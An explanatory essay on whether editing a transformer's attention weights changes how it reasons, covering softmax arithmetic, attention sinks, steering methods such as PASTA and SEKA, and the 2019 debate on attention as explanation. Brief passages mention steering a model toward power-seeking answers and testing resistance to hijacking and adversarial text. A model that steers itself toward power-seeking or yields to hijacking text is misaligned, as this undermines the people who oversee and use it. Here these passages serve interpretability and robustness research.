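# Does changing a model's attention weights change how it reasons?

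## How attention works and what it means to change it

Attention is the part of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, that carries information from one place in a text to another. Numbers called attention weights set how much each position in the text draws on the positions before it. Anyone who can run a model on their own machine can overwrite these numbers while it runs, without retraining it. Researchers now do this to make chatbots keep to their instructions, or to focus an audio model on one speaker in a recording. When the model's answers change as a result, researchers disagree about whether its reasoning has changed too.

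In an invented example, a prompt states that the museum closes on Mondays, that students get in free, that Ana is a student and that today is Monday. Asked whether Ana can visit the museum today, the model answers yes. The user then raises the attention weights on the sentence about Mondays and changes nothing else, and the model answers no, which is correct. An observer says that the model now reasons from the premise about Mondays.

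Changing the attention weights may have changed how the model reasons, but the answer could also have switched from yes to no for simpler reasons. Extra attention to a sentence containing "closes" might make negative words more likely regardless of the question. Or the edit might have helped mainly by drawing attention away from the sentence about free entry. In either case, the answer would improve without the model making the inference that an observer would credit it with. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what an attention weight does inside the model.

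### One attention head

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The larger model in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses 2,880 numbers per token and has 36 layers, each with 64 attention heads. In each layer, the heads copy information between positions, and then a feed-forward network, or MLP, works on each position separately. Both add their results to the vector already at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and writes back into it, but the stream does no processing itself. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

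Attention is the only mechanism in a transformer that mixes information between tokens (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*). So the rule about Mondays can affect the answer only if some head carries it, perhaps over several hops, to the position where the answer appears. This makes attention a sensible place to intervene, but a model does not necessarily use a fact better when more of it reaches that position.

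Within a head, three learned matrices turn the residual-stream vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at position i with the key at each position j that it can see, and each comparison yields a raw score, the attention logit. A function called the softmax converts the logits into weights. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, set out the calculation, which for a single head comes to:

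Logit: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Weight: αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Output: oᵢ = (Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ) Wₒ

Here d is the number of entries in the query vector, and dividing by √d stops the logits from growing large just because the vectors have many entries. The exponentials make every weight positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights from one position add up to 1. The head uses these weights to take a weighted average of the value vectors, which the output matrix Wₒ converts into a vector the head can add to the residual stream.

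The query and key matrices determine where a head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues call these the query-key circuit and the value-output circuit, and show that they are separable, because for a given attention weight, what a source token contributes depends only on that token. In very small models, a single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Its query-key circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its value-output circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", regardless of which word attended.

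Editing a head's attention weights changes how much the head writes from each position, but not what it would write from there. This matters for the museum example because many heads do something simple. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be copying, meaning that attending to a token made that token more likely to come next. If heads like these attend more to "closes", the model becomes more likely to produce "closes" or a similar word, which would not count as reasoning from a premise. Larger models have heads that do more than this. They also have many layers, so one head's output feeds into the queries, keys and values of heads in later layers, and a small edit in an early layer can change the attention of later heads that nobody edited.

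### What happens when one weight goes up

Suppose a head attends to three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. To keep the arithmetic short, we let each token's value be a single number and leave out the output matrix. The exponentials of the logits are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Now suppose we add 2 to the third logit.

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Output for values 1, 1, −1 | Output for values 1, 1, 1 |
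|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.820 | 1 |
| After the edit | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 1 |

With values 1, 1 and −1, the edit cuts the head's output from 0.820 to 0.155. If the three values are equal, the output stays the same, even though the edit still moves a third of the head's attention. A plot of the weights before and after the edit would show the same large shift in both cases.

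The changes in weight always sum to zero, so the other two tokens lose whatever the third gains. The output can change only to the extent that the tokens gaining weight have different values from the tokens losing it.

Some further consequences of the softmax come up again and again in work on attention. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing, since only the differences between logits count. The tokens that the user did not touch keep their ratio to one another: the first and second each lose the same proportion of their weight, a little over a third, so the token that held the most gives up the most. And the size of the shift depends on where the head started. If the target tokens hold a share m of the attention, adding c to their logits turns that share into

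m·eᶜ / (1 − m + m·eᶜ)

which takes 0.090 to 0.422 when c is 2, but takes 0.001 only to 0.007. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026), a study of attention edits in self-driving systems, works from the same algebra. One fixed bias applied to every head in a model is therefore a very uneven intervention. It is strong on heads that already gave the target some attention and close to nothing on heads that ignored it.

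### Attention sinks

In real models, the token that receives the most attention often carries almost no information. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named such tokens attention sinks. It measured attention at the end of 4,096-token texts and found that the first token often received more than half of the total in every layer except the bottom two. Barbero and colleagues found that the share was almost 80% for a typical prompt in Llama 405B, where the first token is a marker for the start of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink by the mismatch between how much attention a token draws and how little it contributes, so a high weight alone does not make a token a sink.

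The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its full weight somewhere. Barbero and colleagues studied a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. At other times it attends to the start marker, whose value vector is the smallest of those they plotted, so the head adds very little to the residual stream and is in effect switched off. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports the same pattern more generally. The first token's keys and values are much smaller than other tokens', and it draws attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) further supports this explanation. When the models were trained with a gate that can shut off a head's output,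 the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

When a head gives most of its attention to a sink, raising its attention to a premise mainly takes attention from the sink, not from competing sentences. Suppose a head gives 0.80 of its attention to the sink, 0.05 to the sentence about Mondays and 0.15 to everything else, including the text about free entry. Adding 2 to the logits of the Monday sentence raises its share to 0.28. About 84% of that gain comes from the sink, and everything else loses only about 0.04. If the sink's value is near zero, the head was adding little to the model's computation before the edit. The edit then increases the Monday sentence's contribution more than fivefold, rather than redirecting the head from a distraction to a premise.

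However, some sink values seem to carry information the model uses. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that removed heads with high sink scores from models that handle sound and video. Removing heads with similar scores had opposite effects on performance, so taking attention away from a sink may do harm.

Some newer models compute attention differently. Each head in the gpt-oss models has a learned extra term in the softmax denominator, which, OpenAI notes, lets the head attend to no token at all. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), this term has no value vector. In such a model the weights on real tokens can sum to less than 1, and an edit can raise that sum by taking weight from the extra term. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan,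 Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, a very large model with a million-token window, use linear attention. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size and has no softmax weights to edit.

### Ways to edit attention

Changing attention at run time in order to change behaviour goes by the name of attention steering, but researchers also edit attention simply to find out what it does. The main kinds of edit are these:

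- Adding a bias to the logits, as in the worked example. Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, played audio language models a recording of six people speaking in turn and asked what one of them talked about. The models described the right speaker on 6 to 16% of trials. Das then picked a hundred heads, added a constant to their logits at every token of the chosen speaker's segment and subtracted it at the other five. The models now described whichever speaker Das chose on 90.7 to 99.0% of trials. A constant of 5 left the heads some of their other attention, while a constant of 10,000 left them attending to almost nothing except the target.

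- Rescaling the weights after the softmax. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) describes an earlier method, PASTA, in this form: it multiplies the weights and then divides by a factor that restores the sum. This sounds like a different edit from the first, but Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, show that it need not be. Adding c to a logit multiplies that token's term in the softmax by eᶜ, so rescaling followed by renormalising is a logit bias under another name. If the user skips the renormalising, the weights no longer sum to 1 and the overall size of the head's output changes as well.

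- Blocking a connection, or attention knockout. The user sets a logit to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. Vaswani and colleagues built the same device into the original transformer to stop a position from attending to later ones. Blocking is never a pure removal. With the third token blocked in the worked example, the first two rise from 0.665 and 0.245 to 0.731 and 0.269.

- Freezing a pattern. Elhage and colleagues propose running a model twice, recording the attention weights the first time and forcing the same weights on it the second time. Any change in the input can then reach the output only through what the heads copy, because where they attend stays fixed. The price, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, observe, is that a frozen pattern gives no account of why a head attended where it did.

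- Changing the queries or keys. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, study methods that add a fixed vector r, at strength λ, to a head's queries. Each logit then shifts by λ(r · kⱼ)/√d. The shift differs from token to token according to the keys, so the user does not pick which tokens gain. The prompt and the model settle that between them.

Many methods loosely called steering instead add a vector to the residual stream. Luo and colleagues treat these methods separately because the vector alters queries, keys, values and MLP outputs all at once, so any change in attention is one of several effects.

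Even editing only the queries can cause errors that look like failures of reasoning. Luo and colleagues measured the disruption using the "focus set", the smallest group of tokens that holds 80% of a head's attention in the unedited model. In prompts of about 250 tokens, this set usually had fewer than 30 tokens, and steering often pulled attention away from them. In one case, they steered a model towards power-seeking answers and gave it a maths word problem. It replied that the cost of the pizza was not provided, although the prompt stated the price. Luo and colleagues attribute the failure to the lost attention, but the loss of attention alone doesn't show that it caused the error.

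### Three claims about an edit

The onlooker's remark could mean any of three things, each stronger than the one before:

1. The edit changed the model's behaviour.
2. The change ran through the edited weights.
3. The change ran through the reasoning pathway that the onlooker names.

Comparing runs with and without the edit is enough to show whether the edit had an effect. Das's speakers are a clear example, since a jump from 16% or less to above 90% leaves little doubt that it did.

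If a bias is confined to the logits of chosen heads, the second claim almost certainly holds, because the edit can affect the model only through attention. The claim can still fail if the code is faulty. Das mentions an audit of the driving-model edits which found that the bias had silently never reached one pathway, so Das checks that attention differs before counting any run. For a vector added to the residual stream, the second claim has to be tested. It is also harder to establish when it names particular heads. Kamath and colleagues had to edit between roughly 3 and 10% of a model's heads to change one answer. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits for the same effect. They guess that heads in later layers had been compensating for the ones they changed.

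Only the third claim is in dispute. A reasoning pathway is the chain of internal components and token positions through which an input or an intermediate step affects the answer. It is different from the chain of thought, which is the text a model may write out before answering. In the museum example, the onlooker has in mind a pathway that starts from the rule about Mondays, combines it with the fact that today is Monday, and reaches "no" through some internal representation of the museum being shut. Extra attention to the rule might act through that pathway, or it might push the answer towards "no" by another route. The changed answer is consistent with both, so telling them apart takes experiments inside the model, such as activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another to measure how much of an effect passes through a given component.

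Another experiment by Kamath and colleagues shows how far a plausible pathway can be from the real one. They asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow, yes or no, and it answered yes. They found one group of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together and another group that does so when they clash, with each group contributing its own signal to the answer. They found no clear evidence for their initial hypothesis, that the model first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the colour in the question. When they edited the query side of these heads, weakening "yellow" and adding "red", attention moved from the first group to the second and the answer changed to no. Someone who had seen only the changed answer and the shifted attention could easily have reported that the edit had disrupted the recall of a banana's colour.

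## The case that editing attention controls reasoning

People who build attention interventions start from the transformer's architecture. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, call attention "the only component that moves information between tokens". So changing what the heads attend to should change the information available to later steps. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) makes the stronger claim that attention mechanisms are "the primary drivers" of a model's reasoning. Guardieiro and colleagues call attention "a direct lever" for giving an instruction more influence.

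Blocking a few attention heads can change a model's answer. Gandikota and colleagues gave a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, an image of a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter. They asked for the letter inside the star. The model identifies the panel with the star while it reads the word "star", and 16 heads, which the researchers call relay heads, carry that result to the colon after which the answer begins. When they blocked these heads from attending to the text, the model kept its answer in only 7.8% of cases. When they blocked 16 random heads from the same layers instead, it kept its answer in 99.8%.

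Blocking a route shows that the model needs it. Builders of steering methods need something more: that extra attention to a premise makes the model use that premise. Guardieiro and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised reasoner. At each step the reasoner has some established facts and a list of if-then rules. Attention picks out the rules whose conditions hold, and their conclusions join the facts. Some rules come from the instruction and the rest compete with it. If m instruction rules and k competing rules apply, adding B to the logits of the instruction's rules raises the push that the competitors need in order to override the instruction by a factor of about

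(m·eᴮ + k) / (m + k)

With one instruction rule, three competitors and a bias of B = 2, the competitors must be 2.6 times as strong to have the same effect. Guardieiro and colleagues checked this on a small model that had learned to solve synthetic logic problems. A larger bias made it harder for adversarial text to disrupt the inference, and accuracy on clean problems fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. The proof also implies that too large a bias would leave facts supplied by the user with too little weight to take effect.

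Attention determines the idealised reasoner's premises only by definition. Whether it does so in a real language model is in dispute, so the case has to rest on experiments.

### Highlighting part of a prompt

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, wanted to do for a language model what bold type does for a human reader. Most later attention steering either builds on their method, PASTA, or competes with it. The user marks part of the prompt, and in certain heads PASTA shrinks the attention on everything else:

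New weight on a marked token: αᵢⱼ / Cᵢ

New weight on any other token: β·αᵢⱼ / Cᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the number that makes the new weights sum to 1. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.01, which has the same effect as adding 4.6 to the logit of every marked token. A head that gave the marked text 5% of its attention now gives it 84%.

Steering every head made LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model with 1,024 heads, do worse on one task than it did with no steering. So Zhang and colleagues steered each head on its own, using 1,000 training examples from each of four tasks, and ranked the heads on each task by the model's accuracy. They kept the heads that ranked in the top few hundred on every task. For LLaMA-7B, steering between 50 and 100 heads worked best. This search finds heads that help when steered, but it doesn't explain why they help.

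PASTA raised LLaMA-7B's average across the four tasks to 95.5%, compared with 67.3% for a plain prompt and 73.5% for a prompt with three worked examples. GPT-J, an older model, averaged 85.2% with PASTA, 45.0% with the plain prompt and 59.7% with the examples. When the search for heads left out the task being tested, PASTA still averaged 85.9% on LLaMA-7B and 77.8% on GPT-J.

Some of these tasks could be done by copying from the marked text, though. In one, the prompt gives an old fact and a new one, for instance that Kevin Garnett was a basketball player but is now a baseball player, and the user marks the new one. The share of cases in which LLaMA-7B favoured the new fact rose from 58.5% to 99.6%. But the marked text contains the word "baseball", so a head that copies what it attends to would produce the same improvement without the model weighing the two facts against each other. The same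 goes for a task in which the model names a person's occupation and the user marks the sentence that states it.

Another task asked for the person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format, and the user marked only the instruction. GPT-J produced valid JSON 91.5% of the time, up from 28.8%, while its accuracy on the occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. LLaMA-7B improved on both measures, so the trade-off isn't inevitable, but the GPT-J result is hard to explain as a general improvement in how the model used its prompt.

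PASTA also has a practical problem. It needs the full table of attention weights, and fast implementations such as FlashAttention save time and memory precisely by never storing that table. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* gets around this with a method called SEKA, which edits the keys before the model computes any weights. SEKA first compares the keys that a passage gets when the prompt asks a question it answers with the keys it gets alongside an irrelevant question. From these it extracts directions that are supposed to encode relevance. Two matrices, P₊ and P₋, project a key onto the directions most and least associated with relevance, and SEKA adds some of each projection to the key of every highlighted token:

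k′ = k + ½(g₊P₊k + g₋P₋k)

The numbers g₊ and g₋ set the strength of the edit. SEKA edits keys only in heads where they shift noticeably between the relevant and the irrelevant question. Keys affect a head's output only through its attention weights, so this is still an attention edit. Unlike PASTA, SEKA doesn't guarantee that a highlighted token gains attention, because the change in each logit also depends on the query.

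The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model favoured the new fact over the old one. The last column gives the results for the same heads with random directions in place of the learned ones.

| Model | Unsteered | PASTA | SEKA | SEKA with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.0 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.6 | 76.8 | 98.9 | 86.3 |
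| Gemma3-4B | 55.0 | 78.4 | 98.0 | 95.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.3 | 68.3 | 98.9 | 63.1 |

The two methods were closer on the occupation task, and PASTA scored higher than SEKA in Gemma3-12B (94.7% to 93.0%). SEKA added 0.03 seconds per prompt and almost no memory, while PASTA added 1.03 seconds per prompt and 23 gigabytes of memory.

In Qwen3-4B, random directions recover about 93% of SEKA's gain, so the learned notion of relevance added little on this task. In Gemma3-12B, they recover only a third. In four of the five models, whatever SEKA found about how models represent relevance doesn't explain most of the improvement.

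Long prompts provide a better test of control. The researchers gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer to a question. Models tend to do worst when that passage is in the middle. Applying SEKA to the whole middle region made accuracy peak there instead of dip, while PASTA mostly left the models below their unsteered scores. The highlighted region held about twenty passages, nearly all of them irrelevant, so the models couldn't succeed just by copying what the user had marked and still had to find the right passage. However, this task tests retrieval rather than inference from the retrieved passage.

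Others have edited attention to make audio models follow a chosen speaker and to stop vision models from describing objects that aren't there. Luo and colleagues describe query-space steering as another way to control a model by rerouting its attention.

### Logic puzzles

*Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) makes the most direct attempt to steer reasoning. Its prompts tag each fact or rule, such as "Rule10" for "All rough, blue things are nice", and include two worked examples that write out which rule is applied at each step. Nguyen and colleagues worried that a tag in the reasoning would lose its connection to a rule far back in the prompt, so they tried to strengthen that connection.

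They plotted attention weights in one model's last layer and noticed three patterns that reminded them of steps in a proof. In "anchor" heads, each token attends mostly to itself. In "copy" heads, a run of tokens attends to an earlier run with the same words, as when the model repeats a new conclusion in its list of known facts. In "aggregation" heads, many later tokens attend to one earlier token. Their method steers the anchor and copy heads, which both appear as diagonal stripes in a plot of the weights. To find these heads, it marks every pair of tokens with a weight above 0.04 and computes the share of marked pairs whose diagonal neighbour is also marked. It steers any head with a share above 0.3, which includes 7 to 20% of heads.

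This is a loose criterion for a logical operation. A head that attends to the previous token regardless of the text would pass it easily. In work on images, Gandikota and colleagues found that heads chosen by causal effect read out a location better than heads chosen by where they attend.

In the heads it selects, the method blocks attention from each tag to every other rule. It also changes the logits from a tag to the words of its own rule, adding

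c × median(S) + b

where S stands for the head's logits and the default settings are c = 1 and b = 0. (With those settings, a head whose median logit is negative would get a penalty instead of a boost.) The next table gives accuracy before and after the edit on four sets of logic problems, with the net number of extra questions answered correctly in brackets.

| Model | ProofWriter (600 questions) | PrOntoQA (500) | Logical Deduction (300) | FOLIO (204) |
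|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 79.7 → 82.5 (+17) | 99.2 → 99.4 (+1) | 88.0 → 89.7 (+5) | 69.6 → 71.1 (+3) |
| OLMo-2 32B | 65.0 → 67.5 (+15) | 92.6 → 93.0 (+2) | 51.3 → 54.3 (+9) | 64.2 → 64.2 (0) |
| Phi-4 14B | 76.3 → 76.3 (0) | 99.4 → 99.0 (−2) | 91.7 → 92.3 (+2) | 70.6 → 72.1 (+3) |

The best gain was larger with a shorter prompt format. Qwen3-32B's score on FOLIO rose from 70.6% to 75.0%, which is nine more questions answered correctly. On GSM8k, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, the same model answered six more correctly.

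Most of these changes are improvements, but they are small. A gain of 17 questions out of 600 could be luck, depending on how many answers flipped in each direction. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports flips in both directions for a different kind of edit, which steers attention heads along directions associated with correct reasoning and leaves the attention weights unchanged. On 256 test problems, one version fixed five answers and broke four, another fixed five and broke three, and a third fixed three and broke seven. Choosing the heads carefully gave no consistent advantage over choosing them at random.

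Even if the gains are real, it's unclear whether they come from better reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues present the method as helping the model focus on the relevant rule at each inference step, but for simplicity they applied it only while the model read the prompt, before it had written any steps. In their ProofWriter template, each tag comes just before its rule, and a token can't attend to later tokens, so a tag can attend to its own rule only if it appears again after the rule. The worked examples in the prompt do repeat their tags, but the new problem's tags are repeated only in the reasoning the model writes, when the edit is no longer active. In the new problem itself, the edit seems to do little except stop each tag from attending to the rules above it. That might well help, perhaps by keeping the rules distinct, but the method's description suggests a different mechanism.

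Nguyen and colleagues' other comparisons don't establish whether linking each tag to its rule causes the gains. They also tried reweighting all heads, and reweighting the aggregation heads instead. In the two 32-billion-parameter models, all three versions beat the baseline, which suggests that the gains there don't depend on picking heads with the right logical pattern. They show a few problems in which the edited model chose a correct rule where the original had chosen a wrong one, and they describe this as typical of the improvements, but their scores count only final answers. A more informative test would have tied each tag to the wrong rule, in the same heads and with the same strength. If accuracy had still risen, the link between the tag and the correct rule couldn't have been the cause.

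### Steering the wrong heads

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of that sort on a different problem. Chatbots are supposed to follow the developer's system prompt when a user's request conflicts with it, but they often don't. When the two conflicted over a point of style, such as whether to answer in English or French, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt about 7 to 11% of the time.

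For each attention head, Zeng and colleagues calculated how much the system instruction and the user instruction each contributed directly to the next token. In the heads where the user instruction contributed more, they multiplied the system instruction's value vectors by 3.5 and the user instruction's by 0.25. After this change, the model followed the system instruction 79 to 86% of the time.

They then varied which heads they steered. Steering a random half of all heads brought the figure to between 59 and 69%. This middling result makes sense, because a random half would include about half of the selected heads. Steering only the heads that their method had *not* selected brought the figure to between 5 and 16%, roughly where it was with no steering. Steering every head worked about as well as steering the selected ones but produced degenerate, repetitive text 14 times as often, though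 still in only 0.29% of cases. These results are good evidence that the effect depends on particular heads and isn't just a result of disturbing the model on a large scale.

This edit changes values rather than attention weights, but Zeng and colleagues point out that the two are closely related. Multiplying a token's value by 3.5 has the same effect on a head's output as multiplying its attention weight by 3.5 without renormalising. The other tokens keep their full contributions, whereas an ordinary attention edit would shrink them. When Zeng and colleagues reweighted attention as PASTA does, but without its search for heads, compliance reached 58–79%, so editing attention also works here, though less well. However, the tests with random and unselected heads used the value edit.

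In the same study, very strong steering raised the model's score for resisting hijacking attempts, but partly because its output had stopped making sense.

### Search heads in Molmo-7B

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that attention controls a step in a longer procedure. It studies Molmo-7B, a vision-language model trained to point. When asked to count the people in a photograph, the model writes the coordinates of each person in turn and then gives the total. Its attention moves from person to person as it writes, although nobody trained it to do so. Haputhanthri and colleagues found the centre of the model's attention on the image as it wrote each pair of coordinates, and compared the two locations. The match was closest in layer 19.

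The close match between attention and the coordinates could be a by-product, so they intervened. They took two objects from the model's list, A and B, and replaced the attention pattern for A with the one for B when the model would have written A's coordinates. They used a causal mediation score to measure how far this moved the model's preference from A's coordinates to B's. They repeated the swap layer by layer, and the score peaked sharply in layer 19, where attention also best matched the coordinates. By testing individual heads, they traced the effect to a small group in that layer, which they named search heads.

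After a swap that sent the model ahead to B, it continued with the object after B and skipped everything in between. After a swap that sent it back to A, it went on to B and then to the objects after B rather than starting again from A, as though it had kept track of what it had already counted. An edit that only made some words more likely probably would not change later steps in such an orderly way.

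Haputhanthri and colleagues found similar heads in Qwen2.5-VL. Accuracy fell substantially when they stopped the top search heads from attending to the image, but changed little when they did the same to random heads or the lowest-scoring heads. They also trained a version of that model to point to objects in random order, and the swaps no longer disrupted it. So attention doesn't control counting this way in every model that points. The effect seems to depend on the model having learned a fixed order.

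The swap may change the later steps only indirectly. Once it has made the model write B's coordinates, the model can read them when it decides where to go next. Gandikota and colleagues found that their model recomputes its place in a list at every token from the answers it has already written. If Molmo does the same, the swap controls which object the model writes down, and that text determines the later steps.

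### How far each result goes

The table grades each result against the three claims that the onlooker in the museum example might be making.

| Result | Changed behaviour? | Through the edited attention weights? | Through the reasoning pathway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Yes, by wide margins | Yes, since it edits nothing else | No test; copying could explain two of the four tasks |
| SEKA | Yes, by wide margins | Yes, since keys act only through the weights | No test; random directions give most of the gain in four of five models |
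| Attention-Aware Intervention | Probably, by a little | Yes, if the gains are real | No test; the edit ends before the written reasoning begins |
| Instruction-hierarchy steering | Yes, by wide margins | Not for the main method, which edits values | It matters which heads are steered, but the task involves little reasoning |
| Search heads | Yes | Yes, most strongly in layer 19 | Partly: from attention to the coordinates the model writes |

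Only the search heads get credit in the last column, because of how the experiment was designed. Haputhanthri and colleagues named an intermediate step, the choice of the next object, and predicted what the model would write if attention controlled that step. They also used attention patterns that the model had produced itself, so the edit didn't put the heads in an unusual state. For the museum in the opening example, a comparable experiment would swap in the attention pattern from a prompt in which the museum closes on Tuesdays, then check whether the model reasons as though Tuesday were the closing day.

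## The dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions

In the work on search heads, the attention weights matched what the model wrote, and an intervention then showed that they controlled it. Many people skip the intervention. They plot a model's attention, see that most of it fell on one word and conclude that the word explains the prediction. In 2019 several papers disputed that conclusion, and researchers still cite them when a model's attention doesn't match its behaviour. Most of the models in those papers were not transformers, though, so only some of the findings apply to a modern language model.

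### Attention in recurrent models

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly tested bidirectional LSTMs. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector, called the hidden state, at each word. A bidirectional LSTM reads the text in both directions, so the hidden state at each word can carry information from anywhere in the text. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and an output layer turns that average into a prediction. These models therefore have one set of attention weights per prediction, whereas a transformer has many attention heads in each of many layers, each with its own weights.

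Jain and Wallace trained models to classify film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital discharge summaries, to answer questions about a passage, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should produce different predictions.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in the word's input, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The other was the change in the prediction when the word was deleted. The paper measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the datasets, the average τ ranged from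 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and deletion. Gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either.

When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that much of the disagreement between them occurs because the LSTM mixes information from different words. The hidden state at "waste" also reflects the words around it, so a large weight on that hidden state is not the same as a large weight on the word "waste".

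Next, they kept the hidden states fixed and edited only the weights. They shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. Many predictions barely changed, even when the model had concentrated its attention on a few words. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured this difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed about 0.69, and for many texts the search found weights whose divergence was close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights picked out "waste" and the altered ones picked out "was". With either set, the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive.

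One exception was diabetes. When the model predicted that a patient had it, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words in the discharge summary are enough to identify the disease.

These results are less surprising if neighbouring hidden states in an LSTM hold much the same information, since moving attention between similar vectors barely changes their weighted average. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020), a later review of the debate, describes work by Mohankumar and colleagues, who found that LSTM hidden states were very similar to one another. After training that made the states more diverse, removing highly attended states changed the model's decisions more easily.

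Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the importance of the hidden states the attention layer receives, regardless of how those states relate to the original words. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the model's classification changed. The models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, and the main version attended to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per document. Zeroing the largest weight changed the classification in roughly 9 to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. Zeroing a random sentence's weight changed it much less often, so the weights carried some information.

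Serrano and Smith then removed hidden states in order of importance until the classification changed. A good ranking of importance should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without this mixing, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better.

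A model may be using a sentence even if removing it has little effect. Serrano and Smith point out that a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify the question. The model could be using all of them.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted that attention correlates poorly with other measures of importance, but they objected to what Jain and Wallace concluded from the altered weights.

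Part of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection concerns the word "explanation". Some researchers use it for any account of a decision that a person would find plausible, whether or not it describes what the model did. On that definition, one prediction can have several acceptable explanations, so finding a second set of weights doesn't discredit the first. Others require a faithful account, which describes how the model actually reached its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that alternative weights matter on this stricter definition. Someone who says that a model reasons from the rule about Mondays is claiming to give a faithful account.

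Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention weights are "not a primitive", because the model computes them with parameters it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those parameters and chose new weights separately for each text. Nobody had shown that any trained model would produce these new weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter would not treat them as an equally good account of the prediction. It was also not surprising that the search for new weights succeeded, since for a film review of average length it could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single number.

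This is a strong objection to using altered weights as evidence about how a model normally works. It matters less for attention steering, because overwriting the weights already detaches them from the parameters that compute them. But it does suggest that steering may force a head into a pattern it would never produce by itself.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, using LSTMs on the classification tasks that have two possible labels:

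- **Uniform weights.** They trained the model with equal attention on every word. If it does as well as the ordinary model, the task doesn't need attention, and the dataset can't tell us much about whether attention explains anything.
- **Random seeds.** They trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway.
- **Borrowed weights.** They trained a simple network that processes each word separately, and combined its outputs using fixed weights taken from the LSTM. If the LSTM's weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't help another model.
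- **A trained adversary.** They trained a second LSTM to match the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible. A single set of parameters had to work for every text.

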